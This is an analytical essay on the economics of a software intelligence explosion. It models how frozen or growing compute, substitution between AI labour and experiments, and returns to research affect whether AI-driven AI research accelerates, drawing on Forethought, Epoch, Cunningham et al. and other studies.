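If training efficiency is the right measure of software, labour needs a weight of at least 0.84 for progress to accelerate. If including gains in ability doubles the count of software doublings, a weight of about one half is enough. So the two estimates differ in the weight given to compute and in what counts as a doubling of software. Greenblatt's guesses fall in between. With algorithms improving 3.5-fold a year, the middle of his range, the formula gives about 0.9.

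The low estimate leaves out academic research, which OpenAI's staff draw on. Academic labour and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the growth of research input and raise r. But with labour's weight at one third and software measured by training efficiency, r would reach 1 only if total research input had grown by about 44% a year instead of tripling.

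A budget share is also indirect evidence. Cunningham and colleagues use the same principle and point out that even if companies divide their money badly, the shares still show what the companies believe each input is worth. But a company may buy chips for a future product, or because it fears a shortage, rather than for this year's research. I find the low estimate more transparent than Forethought's correction but not clearly more reliable, because its weight for compute is based on one company's budget for one year.

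### Do the best ideas need a lot of compute?

Growth accounting divides credit between labour and compute without separating out individual inventions. In the University of Chicago study reported by Epoch AI, Henry Josephson and his team instead examined individual advances in language models since about 2017. They sorted them into advances that help at every scale and advances that help mainly when a developer has a lot of compute.

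The team tested several advances on a reduced version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. They measured how much extra compute the model would have needed to predict text equally well without each advance. Three methods that help at every scale together gave a gain equal to using about 3.5 times the compute. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs, gave no gain in training at this size, though it has become important in large models. The team's review of earlier work suggested that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale. Advances like these, which help most at large scale, may account for about 99% of the total gain.

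The Chinese developer DeepSeek is a real example of a company working under chip restrictions. The final training run of its DeepSeek-V3 model took 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million hours on more powerful chips. This shows how much software can make up for limited hardware. But according to Epoch AI, the methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale, and a company with only small machines might not have found them worthwhile.

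Tom Davidson, who co-wrote both of Forethought's studies of r, objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress did not slow as the number of near-frontier training runs fell. Josephson replied that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more than researchers had a few years earlier. If he is right, these experiments grew with the hardware and helped produce the progress that Forethought credits mostly to labour. With hardware frozen, they would stop growing, and the cut from 4 to 3 would be too small.

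However, the study does not show that frozen hardware would stop progress. A developer at full automation would still have the largest computers in the world and could test any idea whose benefits appear at that scale. It would miss only the ideas that need larger computers, and nobody knows how many of these there are. The evidence is also limited. The team ran no large-scale tests and based its classification partly on earlier publications. It did not study fine-tuning or methods that give a model more time to think, which may need much less compute to develop. Nearly all of the scale-dependent advances it found were the transformer and its descendants, so the 99% figure mostly reflects one family of inventions.

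Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of what a dependence on scale would mean. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute, and suppose that

capability = min(A, T) × T

With T frozen at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to a million adds nothing. AI researchers could keep inventing better algorithms, but the developer would have no hardware on which those algorithms made a difference. The real relationship is surely less rigid. But the usual way of estimating software progress counts any gain not explained by compute as an improvement in algorithms, so it can't be used to distinguish this case from one in which better algorithms help equally at every scale.

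### What the measurements from 2026 can show

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., September 2026) avoids some of these problems by addressing the narrower question of how much more capable the next generation of AI becomes when the current one improves. Adding experiment compute, inference compute and data to the paper's basic model doesn't change the form of the condition for acceleration, but any input that stays scarce can then weaken the self-improvement loop as capabilities grow.

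Compute and data grow in response to AI only in another version of the model, where better AI raises output (either the whole economy's or one company's revenue) and the proceeds pay for more chips and data. Acceleration then depends on the combined strength of the software loop, the purchase of training compute and data, and the purchase of research compute. Cunningham and colleagues do not calibrate this version. They hold compute fixed because that is simpler and because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

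The calibration multiplies three quantities, and progress accelerates if the product is above 1. The first, the returns to research, is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and total research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. Research effort here includes experiment compute, so the effect of extra chips is not attributed to researchers. The second, the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, is about 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. The third is the increase in research effort for each extra point on the index, which has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15%, for progress to accelerate.

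Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold increase in productivity. That is a compound gain of about 9% per point, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, but they also expect the productivity gain from each point to be rising.

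The result is sensitive to the first quantity. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms improve threefold a year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold for all parts of AI development together. Using the tenfold figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, which 9% would exceed. However, technical workers surveyed by METR reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and even a doubling over 16 points is only about 4% per point, which is below that threshold. In their note for METR, two members of the Cunningham team call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

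Other measurements from 2026 show AI taking a larger part in research. According to company figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

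These figures help estimate the initial speed-up, and a reported fourfold gain before full automation makes Forethought's median of 8 seem less extreme. They are much less useful for estimating r. Someone who writes code four times faster does not necessarily make four times as many discoveries, and a single speed-up does not show whether the next doubling of software will be harder than the last.

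They also don't show what would happen on frozen hardware, because all of them come from a period of rapid compute growth. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, or roughly elevenfold in two years. OpenAI's 100-fold increase is an especially clear example. Part of the productivity gain came from running far more AI rather than from making it more capable, and a developer with fixed compute could run more only by taking chips away from experiments or customers. The 9% per point is calculated as if the whole gain came from capability, so it probably overstates the strength of the loop in a frozen-hardware model.

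Experiments could separate the two effects. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising both labour and compute, perhaps with AI systems in place of human researchers to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Labour's weight would be close to a third if doubling only the researchers raised research output by about 25%, and close to a half if it raised output by about 40%.

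## What steady compute growth changes in the equations

The less weight labour has in research, the more a developer loses when its compute stops growing, and the more it gains if new chips keep arriving. Eth and Davidson note twice in their report that hardware will probably not stay constant after full automation, so an intelligence explosion should be even more likely than their fixed-hardware analysis implies. But a short mathematical argument that has circulated in online discussion of these models implies that exponential growth in compute doesn't change the odds of an intelligence explosion at all.

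### Why constant growth seems to add nothing

The argument is about effective compute, the product of software and physical compute.

1. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. If software doubles four times a year and compute doubles twice, effective compute doubles six times.
2. An explosion requires more than fast growth. The growth rate of effective compute must itself keep rising.
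3. Compute that grows exponentially has a constant growth rate, by definition.
4. Adding a constant to the growth rate of software makes the total higher but cannot make it rise over time.
5. Effective compute therefore accelerates only if software accelerates, and compute drops out of the condition.

On this view, growing compute shortens every doubling time but doesn't change the chance of an explosion. Software that is already accelerating would keep accelerating without new chips, and software that is only growing exponentially still gives an exponential when multiplied by exponentially growing compute. The one exception is compute whose own growth rate keeps rising. That would require AI to speed up chip design or production, which is a different and slower feedback loop.

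The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion that compute drops out is weak because it treats software and compute as independent. Critics object that a developer with more compute can run more experiments and so find better algorithms sooner. It can also run larger experiments, which may reveal algorithms that are useful only at scale. In both cases, the growth of compute affects the growth rate of software, so the total growth rate could rise even though compute grows at a constant rate. Some critics add that better algorithms would help to produce more chips, but that is the slower loop again, and the objection doesn't depend on it.

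*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) offers some support for the original argument. In its model, a small improvement in AI's research ability makes later research more productive but also uses up some of the easier improvements. Dividing the gain in productivity by the added difficulty gives a "reproduction number". The effects of the improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. Extra compute, money or staff speed up progress by increasing the amount of research done per month, but they scale the gain and the difficulty equally, so they don't change the reproduction number or whether progress is self-amplifying.

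This result doesn't fully settle the dispute. Burtsev's calculation assumes that the overall pace of research changes slowly, which isn't true if compute keeps doubling. Burtsev also allows for bottlenecks, such as limited capacity for experiments, that stop part of the gain from reaching the next AI system. Where experiments are the bottleneck, extra compute could raise the reproduction number after all.

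### Putting growing compute into the law of motion

An appendix to Forethought's study gives a law of motion that includes experiment compute explicitly, so we can use it to work out what happens when compute grows, but the study then holds compute constant. The derivation and figures below for growing compute are new work based on that equation, not results Forethought reports.

With AI doing all the research, the growth rate of software is

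g_S ∝ S^(λα − β) × C^(λ(1 − α))

As before, λ reflects how well researchers work in parallel, α is the weight of labour against experiments, and β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. Because the right-hand side is a product of powers, its own growth rate is a weighted sum:

growth rate of g_S = (λα − β) × g_S + λ(1 − α) × g_C

The term containing g_S represents the software feedback loop and is positive only if r is above 1. The term containing g_C is missing from the argument about constant growth. This term is constant, but it adds to the growth rate of the growth rate, so steady compute growth raises the pace of software research by the same percentage every year.

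This version assumes new chips go only to experiments. If they also run more AI researchers, labour is proportional to S × C, and the weight on g_C rises from λ(1 − α) to λ. This doubles the effect of compute growth if labour and experiments are weighted equally.

Cunningham and colleagues derive an equation of the same form for a general measure of research effort. In it, the growth rate of progress rises with the growth of research effort and falls as existing progress makes new ideas harder to find. Splitting research effort into AI labour and experiment compute turns their equation into the one above.

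In this model, extra compute multiplies the pace of research by the same factor at every level of software. Software therefore follows the same path with growing compute as with fixed hardware, but faster, and the speedup increases as compute grows. Suppose λ is 0.6 and α is 0.5, Forethought's central values, and compute doubles every year. If the new compute goes only to experiments, software advances as far in the first year as it would in 1.1 years on fixed hardware, and as far in the first ten years as it would in 34. If the new compute also runs AI researchers, the figures are 1.2 years and about 150.

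### Returns below 1

With the same values of λ and α, setting β to 0.5 gives an r of 0.6. If hardware is fixed, each doubling of software takes about 15% longer than the last, so progress fizzles.

If compute doubles every year and goes only to experiments, each doubling makes research about 23% faster. Two thirds of a doubling, or eight months of compute growth, cancels the 15% slowdown, so software settles at one doubling every eight months, or 1.5 a year. If compute also runs AI researchers, each doubling of compute makes research 52% faster. Four months of compute growth then cancel the slowdown, and software settles at 3 doublings a year.

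Software progress returns to this settled pace if it drifts away. If software improves faster, new compute can't keep up with the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and progress slows. If software improves more slowly, compute growth speeds it up again. So when r is below 1, growing compute produces steady exponential progress, whereas with fixed hardware progress would fizzle out.

But reaching that pace takes years. The table starts from Forethought's median speed-up, with a first doubling in about 11.4 days on fixed hardware, and holds r at 0.6 throughout.

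| | Frozen compute | Compute doubles yearly, experiments only | Compute doubles yearly, experiments and AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software doublings after 1 year | 12.6 | 13.3 | 13.9 |
| After 3 years | 19.7 | 21.9 | 24.4 |
| After 10 years | 28 | 37 | 47 |
| Doublings per year at the end of year 10 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

The largest gap between the columns grows from little more than one doubling after one year to about 19 doublings after ten years, a factor of more than 500,000.

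Steady progress isn't necessarily fast. Both settled rates in this example are slower than the recent pace, which Forethought estimates at four doublings a year. If compute instead grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's stock of AI chips, software would settle at 2.6 or 5.2 doublings a year.

The settled pace also depends heavily on r. For each doubling of compute, software eventually doubles

(1 − α)/α × r/(1 − r)

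times if compute goes only to experiments. If compute also runs AI researchers, the first factor becomes 1/α. With α at 0.5 and r at 0.9, software doubles 9 or 18 times for each doubling of compute. As r approaches 1, the settled pace rises without limit, so in practice there may be little difference between an r slightly below 1 and an r slightly above it.

Progress can accelerate for years even with r below 1. Suppose r is 0.9, and full automation only doubles the pace of software research, from four doublings a year to eight. On fixed hardware, the pace falls to about five doublings a year after three years. If compute doubles yearly and also runs AI researchers, the pace rises to about 13 over the same period. Someone watching only software would see progress accelerate and might conclude that r was above 1. Burtsev similarly warns that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient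 evidence that AI research has become self-amplifying.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives the most sceptical estimate of r, 0.32, based on software improving at 1.6 doublings a year. Even with these pessimistic inputs, the formula implies that software would end up improving somewhat faster than that if OpenAI's compute kept growing at its recent rate after full automation. The pace would settle at about 1.8 doublings a year if the new compute went only to experiments, or 2.6 if it also ran AI researchers.

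All of these settled rates depend on r staying constant. In Forethought's simulation, r falls with each doubling of software, and the settled rate would fall with it. Growing compute could then prolong software progress but not sustain it indefinitely.

### Returns of 1 and above

If r is exactly 1, software progress is steady on frozen hardware but accelerates if compute grows, even at a constant rate. With λ at 0.6, α at 0.5 and compute doubling yearly, the pace of software progress rises by 23% a year, or by 52% if compute also runs AI researchers. This contradicts the claim that exponential compute can never push effective compute beyond exponential growth.

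The exception is narrow because r would have to equal exactly 1. Eth and Davidson think this is very unlikely by chance, but they suggest that people might keep progress close to this point by restricting it when it seemed too fast and relaxing the restrictions when it seemed too slow. They compare this to how countries imposed and lifted lockdowns during the Covid pandemic. Growing compute would make this balance harder to keep, because the restrictions would have to keep offsetting the effect of the added compute.

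When r is above 1, software accelerates in both scenarios, and growing compute makes the acceleration happen sooner. If r stayed at Forethought's median of 1.2 forever, which is unrealistic, software would reach infinity in a finite time, as in the toy example. The date when it does so is a convenient measure of how early the acceleration comes.

| Initial speed-up from full automation | Frozen compute | Compute doubles yearly, experiments only | Compute doubles yearly, experiments and AI researchers |
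|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 11 months | 10 months | 9 months |
| 2-fold | 3.7 years | 2.7 years | 2.2 years |

Growing compute shortens the takeoff by a month or two if full automation initially speeds up software progress eightfold, but by a year or more if the initial speed-up is only twofold. A slower start gives chips more time to accumulate before the acceleration ends.

The law of motion puts no lower limit on how long it takes to turn an idea into a better AI system. In Burtsev's model, an improvement helps later research only once a successor system is in use. With a reproduction number of 1.2, the effect of a small improvement therefore takes at least 3.8 development cycles to double, however much research the developer can do in each cycle. More compute would remove this limit only if it also shortened the cycle.

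### What growing compute adds in the first year

The long-run behaviour of the equations may matter less than how much happens in the year after full automation. Forethought says that compute will probably still be growing then and would drive additional progress. Its assumptions allow an estimate of how much. It puts the growth of effective training compute at about tenfold a year. Crediting half of that growth, on a log scale, to hardware implies that physical compute has been growing about 3.2-fold a year. The table assumes that this growth continues after full automation and keeps the simulation's other inputs at their medians.

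| r at the start | Frozen compute | Growing compute, experiments only | Growing compute, experiments and AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 years of progress | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 1.2 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 5.8 |

Half a year of each increase comes directly from the new compute, because hardware accounted for half of each year's past progress. The rest comes from faster software research. Compute growth adds less to runs that start with a very high r, because their software is already close to its limit by the end of the year even on frozen hardware. With r at 2.4, the run on frozen hardware completes about 82 of the 88 available doublings.

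For the median run, growing compute adds between one and one and a half years of progress to the first year. This is much less than the effect of doubling r from 0.6 to 1.2. But runs that fell slightly short of three years of progress on fixed hardware would reach it if compute kept growing, so more than 57% of Forethought's runs would fit three years of progress into one.

These calculations include the extra experiments that growing compute makes possible, but not the critics' other point, that larger experiments might reveal new kinds of algorithm. If compute grows, larger experiments become possible, so at least part of Forethought's cut in r from 3 to 1.7 no longer applies. Removing the cut entirely would raise the median r from 1.2 to about 2.1. With an equally wide range around that median, r would start above 1 in about 84% of runs instead of 58%.

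This would be a real change in the odds of acceleration, and it is the best reason to think steady compute growth makes even a lasting acceleration more likely. But 84% is probably too high for a fast takeoff. On Forethought's figures, software has recently doubled about 2.4 times for each doubling of compute. In the median run it would double more than 20 times, so researchers would exhaust the ideas suited to each scale of compute long before the next one arrived. The cut should shrink substantially only if software progress is slow enough for hardware to keep up.

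Growing compute would also matter more if AI researchers were poor substitutes for experiments. Forethought considers one formula in which research on fixed compute could never exceed about 30 times its current pace, however many AI researchers a developer had, but more compute would raise that limit.

### Which definition each side needs

For a given range of r, steady compute growth barely changes the odds of an explosion under either of two definitions. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only when AI capabilities reach infinity in a finite time. Under the law of motion, this requires r to be above 1 whether compute is frozen or growing exponentially. A slightly weaker definition requires only that the growth rate rise without limit, which adds the case where r is exactly 1 and compute is growing. This addition matters little because no plausible range of estimates gives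 that single value a noticeable probability.

The argument that exponential compute growth makes no difference is therefore right about long-run acceleration, as long as growing compute doesn't change r. But its reasoning is faulty, because compute does affect the growth rate of software. When r is below 1, the increasing difficulty of finding ideas eventually cancels that effect.

Eth and Davidson claim that growing compute makes "an intelligence explosion" more likely. They do not claim this about a software intelligence explosion, which they define as excluding hardware growth. They describe an intelligence explosion as a period of very rapid and accelerating progress that results in significantly superhuman AI. The acceleration has to last long enough to produce such AI, but not forever. Growing compute makes this more likely because it adds progress of its own, speeds up software research,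 and can produce a temporary acceleration even when r is below 1.

A definition based on a stated amount of progress within a year supports their claim more directly. It is also easier to apply to real events, because even a self-amplifying period has to end. Burtsev's reproduction number falls towards zero as AI approaches a fixed limit on what research can achieve. But the threshold is arbitrary, and a run can cross it without accelerating. If an explosion means at least two years of AI progress in one year, the run that starts with r at 0.6 doesn't qualify on fixed hardware, where it makes 1.5 years of progress. With growing compute it makes 2.1 years of progress and qualifies, even though its software progress slows throughout the year.

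## When experiment compute limits progress in each scenario

In the equations so far, AI researchers can make up for any shortage of experiments. If labour and experiments count equally, a developer whose experiment compute never grows can still make research a thousand times faster by increasing labour a millionfold. Sceptics doubt this. As Forethought summarises their case, machine learning is empirical, so researchers have to run experiments to learn what works, and past a certain point, adding more AI systems to write code doesn't help. If the sceptics are right, fixed hardware limits how fast research can go, and new chips might raise that limit.

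### The ceiling on frozen hardware

Economists model this kind of shortage with a production function that has a "constant elasticity of substitution" (CES). For AI research it reads

R = [α × L^ρ + (1 − α) × C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

L and C here are multiples of today's labour and experiment compute, so R equals 1 today, and α is still the weight of labour. The new parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other, with an elasticity of substitution of 1/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0 the elasticity is 1, and the formula becomes the L^α × C^(1−α) of the earlier sections. If ρ is negative, the elasticity is below 1, and a scarce input limits how much an abundant one can contribute.

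Now freeze compute at C = 1, give both inputs equal weight and let labour grow without limit. With ρ negative, L^ρ shrinks towards 0, which leaves

highest possible R = 0.5^(1/ρ)

The table shows how fast research becomes, relative to today, as labour grows on frozen compute.

| ρ | Elasticity | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 100,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 6 |
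| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute a weight of two-thirds, which at ρ = −0.2 lowers the ceiling from 32 to about 8. At the same ρ, Greenblatt's weight of 0.4 raises it from 32 to about 98. Duplicated work also lowers the ceiling. Forethought's note treats R as the pace of progress, but if the pace rises only with R^0.6, as it does when λ is 0.6, a ceiling of 32 becomes 8.

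A developer would notice the shortage well before reaching the ceiling, because each extra researcher adds less as experiments become scarce. With equal weights today, the effective weight of labour falls to L^ρ/(1 + L^ρ), where L is labour relative to today's. Forethought's simulation starts with 900 times today's labour. At ρ = −0.2, the effective weight of labour would then be 0.2 instead of 0.5, and doubling the workforce would speed up research by 15% instead of 41%. The returns to software research, r, would fall in proportion, from Forethought's median of 1.2 to about 0.5. Full automation would still greatly speed up research, but progress would then slow.

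### The argument from manufacturing

The best-known argument for a low ceiling comes from Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). Epoch's writers point out that experiment compute and software efficiency have both grown faster in AI than in other fields of software, each by three to four times a year, and suspect that this is no coincidence. They add that programmers have been automating their own work for decades, with specialised libraries and lately with AI tools, and that no explosion of research followed. (They wrote this before Anthropic's staff reported the fourfold productivity gain of 2026.)

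Epoch had no measurement of ρ for AI research, so it used an estimate from manufacturing. Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American factories at 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch says that with this value, a software-only explosion would fizzle out before software had improved tenfold. But it calls all its evidence low quality and says it can't rule out that AI research is unusual.

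Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's reply, calculated the ceiling of 6 but was not sure where the tenfold figure came from. The formula can produce it. With equal weights, progress on frozen compute stops accelerating once labour has grown by a factor of

(2r − 1)^(−1/ρ)

where r is the value before any shortage sets in. At ρ = −0.4 and r = 1.2, acceleration ends after labour, and therefore software, has improved 2.3-fold. Acceleration would last through a tenfold improvement only if r began above about 1.8. So Epoch's figure is reasonable if factories are a good guide to AI research.

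Davidson thinks economists' estimates of ρ, which range from about −1.2 to −0.15, are a poor guide to an intelligence explosion. Most come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude. Chan and colleagues have a similar worry about growth models in general, which researchers have checked only against economies growing by a few percent a year.

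Estimates over longer periods also tend to put ρ closer to 0. Davidson borrows the economist Charles Jones's explanation that a factory that suddenly gains workers has too few machines for them at first, but its managers eventually find production methods that suit the new mix. AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise their work in days or weeks. They would also need only one productive route, so if experiments at scale became the bottleneck, they could turn to scaffolding, better data or extrapolation from small tests, whichever made the best use of abundant labour.

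Another reply is that factory data show what happens when a firm adds workers, not when its workers become smarter or faster. For *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked eight current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there than if everyone were average. The median answer was 6.25 times, and nearly two-thirds of the gain, on a log scale, came from choosing better experiments. A researcher who chooses better experiments learns more from the same chips, a kind of substitution that factory data can't show.

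Davidson bases his own range for ρ, −0.2 to 0, mainly on which ceilings on the speed of software progress he finds plausible. He imagines trillions of maximally intelligent researchers joining the field today with no new chips. He finds a ceiling below 10 times today's pace implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. These judgements exclude nearly all the economic estimates of ρ.

But the researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were less optimistic and expected the time experiments take to keep limiting progress. Their average answer implied that a 900-fold increase in labour would make software improve about 10 times faster. The formula gives the same result at ρ = −0.2, the pessimistic end of Davidson's range. The interviews don't establish that ρ is −0.2, because duplicated work could limit progress to a similar speed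 even if ρ were 0.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates show how unreliable judgements about the ceiling can be. They multiplied their guesses for each way AI researchers could save on experiments, such as debugging designs and stopping runs early, and got a 417-fold speedup in research. They thought this was too high and settled on 25, based mostly on surveys. For superintelligence, they forecast 2,000 times the human-only pace without more training compute, which is possible with equal weights only if ρ is above about −0.09. They have since replaced this forecast with a newer model.

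Davidson concludes that compute bottlenecks probably won't matter much in the early stages of an explosion but could well stop it later. He argues that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar speeds until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. This overstates the similarity, since the speeds already differ by a factor of three when labour has grown a thousandfold. The gap matters even more for acceleration, because that depends on how much each additional researcher contributes.

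He gives a 10–40% chance that a software intelligence explosion will happen despite compute bottlenecks. He defines such an explosion as growth of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute in under a year, without more hardware. That is about five years of progress at the recent rate of tenfold a year, so his forecast is roughly compatible with Forethought's later simulation, in which 57% of runs fitted at least three years of progress into one year and 18% fitted at least ten. Forethought contrasts the simulation with Epoch's forecast because Forethought expects an explosion to last for at least several orders of magnitude instead of one. However, the simulation accounts for scarce compute only by lowering r, and it doesn't include the kind of ceiling that a negative ρ creates.

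### How the ceiling moves when compute grows

None of these forecasts shows what new chips would do to the ceiling. The calculation below extends the CES formula to growing compute and is not part of Forethought's note. Taking C outside the brackets gives

R = C × [α × (L/C)^ρ + (1 − α)]^(1/ρ)

The term in brackets depends only on L/C, the amount of labour per unit of experiment compute. With equal weights, R approaches C × 0.5^(1/ρ) as labour grows without limit, so the maximum R is proportional to compute. At ρ = −0.2, ten times the compute raises this maximum from 32 to 320 times today's speed.

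How soon research approaches the ceiling depends on how the developer divides new chips between AI researchers and experiments. If theproportions stay the same, labour is proportional to software times compute (S × C), so labour per unit of experiment compute is proportional to S, just as on frozen hardware. At ρ = −0.2, research reaches half its maximum speed when that ratio is about 14,000 times today's. Growing compute therefore raises the ceiling on research speed, but doesn't change the level of software at which research approaches it.

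| | Frozen compute | Ten times the compute, also running AI researchers | Ten times the compute, experiments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum research speed | 32 | 320 | 320 |
| Half of that speed | 16 | 160 | 160 |
| Growth in S × labour per chip needed to reach half | 14,000-fold | 14,000-fold | 140,000-fold |

The last row combines software improvements with any jump in the workforce at the moment of automation. If all the new chips go to experiments, software can improve ten times further before experiment compute limits progress. This would be sensible for a developer close to that limit, because its extra researchers would have little to test. Further from the limit, new chips are more useful if some of them run AI researchers.

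In a fast takeoff, though, software would grow faster than compute under either allocation. Software doubles 35 times in the first year of Forethought's median run, while compute growing 3.2-fold a year doubles about 1.7 times. That compute growth would raise the ceiling from 32 to about 102. Changing ρ from −0.2 to −0.12 would raise it about twice as much on a log scale. If duplicated work makes the pace proportional to R^0.6, a year of compute growth only doubles the highest possible pace.

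The scenarios differ more over a longer period. On frozen hardware, research input can't rise above its ceiling while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress fizzles even if r began above 1. If compute keeps growing, software eventually doubles λ/β times for each doubling of compute. In the earlier analysis of steady compute growth, progress settled at a steady pace only if r was below 1. With ρ below 0, it settles for any positive β, and r affects only how fast progress gets before then.

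Forethought's central values, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.25, imply 2.4 software doublings per doubling of compute. If compute grows 3.2-fold a year, software doubles about four times a year, the same as the recent pace. An unlimited supply of AI researchers would therefore cause a burst of progress, possibly a very large one, after which software would improve about as fast as it did before automation.

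### Two ways of counting experiments

All of this assumes that a chip-hour of experiments is equally useful whatever the state of the software. Davidson considers this a mistake, because researchers need experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs.

Suppose a useful experiment means training an AI system of some fixed capability. The number of experiments is then proportional to C × S, so it rises as software improves, even if hardware is fixed. Each doubling of software doubles both the AI workforce and the number of experiments it can run. Experiments therefore don't become scarcer relative to AI workers, and they impose no ceiling, even with a strongly negative ρ. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β.

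Counting experiments at fixed capability does not make the test much easier to pass. If better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, it did so for past researchers too, who must then have had more experiments than the growth of compute suggests. Each doubling of their research input therefore produced less progress, so the estimate of β has to rise. At ρ = 0, the higher β exactly offsets the benefit of the extra experiments, and a field that fell short of the threshold before still falls short. The growth rates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* give a λ/β of 0.58, compared with an r of 0.32 under the usual count, and both values imply a fizzle. The change in counting therefore matters only when ρ is below 0, where it removes the ceiling.

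Efficiency gains must also carry over from running models to training them. AI researchers are trained models being run, while many experiments are training runs. An advance that halves the compute needed to run a model may not reduce the compute needed to train one. If the compute needed per experiment fell more slowly than the compute needed per AI researcher, a shortage of experiments could still develop.

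Sceptics can instead count only near-frontier experiments. If such an experiment takes 1% of the compute of the largest training run, a developer can run

100 × experiment compute / compute of the largest run

of them. Software drops out, because better algorithms improve the experiment and the large run equally. A developer whose experiment compute equals its largest run can afford 100 near-frontier experiments. If it triples both, it can still afford only 100. If it triples its experiment compute but makes its largest run five times bigger, the number falls to 60. The number rises, to 300, only if it triples its experiment compute and leaves the largest run alone.

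| | Frozen compute and frozen largest run | Largest run grows as fast as compute | Largest run grows faster than compute | Compute grows, largest run doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments at fixed capability | Rise with software | Rise with software and compute | Rise with software and compute | Rise with software and compute |
| Near-frontier experiments | Constant | Constant | Fall | Rise with compute |

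In the middle two columns, growing compute does not ease a shortage of near-frontier experiments. If only those experiments count and ρ is negative, the maximum research speed is the same as on fixed hardware, or lower, and software progress would eventually fizzle out even as compute grows. Counting experiments leaves out that more compute would still improve each AI system directly, and that larger runs might reveal algorithms that smaller ones can't.

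Instead of scaling up, a developer could avoid the shortage by training systems of the same capability with less and less compute, using the savings for experiments, and building a much larger system once its software was far better. This works as long as research on systems of that capability keeps producing advances that carry over to larger ones. The developer must also delay using its new chips for a better product, which is hard in a race with competitors.

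Davidson's main objection to the near-frontier count is that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past decade, even though the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute and near-frontier experiments became rarer. But the number of researchers also grew, and if ρ is moderately negative, their extra work could have made up for having fewer of these experiments. The lack of a slowdown is therefore stronger evidence against a hard bottleneck than against a mild one.

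Historical data pose a different problem for models that use raw compute as an input. The CES formula is symmetric, so scarce labour should hold back abundant compute as well. A commenter on Davidson's argument estimated that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and research labour by only three or four. With ρ at −0.4, labour should by now be the scarce input, and AI companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute, but that share has not shrunk. Davidson found this persuasive against strongly negative values of ρ when the input is raw compute, but not when it is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has grown much less.

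The better count depends on where advances come from. The University of Chicago study described earlier supports the near-frontier count, since the largest gains it found depended on scale. But Epoch AI quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that leading companies regularly find improvements worth about 1.2 times the compute, sometimes 2 times, and only rarely 10 times. Thirteen improvements of 1.2 times compound to about 10 times. If researchers can test these smaller improvements on small models, a developer that can run few near-frontier experiments would still have many useful experiments to run.

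### Evidence from four AI companies

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to replace the borrowed manufacturing figure with a direct estimate. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, they first derive what an explosion on fixed hardware requires at each elasticity of substitution. In the notation used here:

| Elasticity between labour and compute | Condition for an explosion |
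|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ/β > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | λα/β > 1 |
| Below 1 | β < 0 |

The last condition means that ideas become easier to find as software improves. If that were true, a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without any AI help. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, so for them an elasticity below 1 nearly rules out a software-only explosion. (The result assumes that better software doesn't make experiments cheaper. They accepted, when a commenter raised the point, that it fails if experiments count at fixed capability.)

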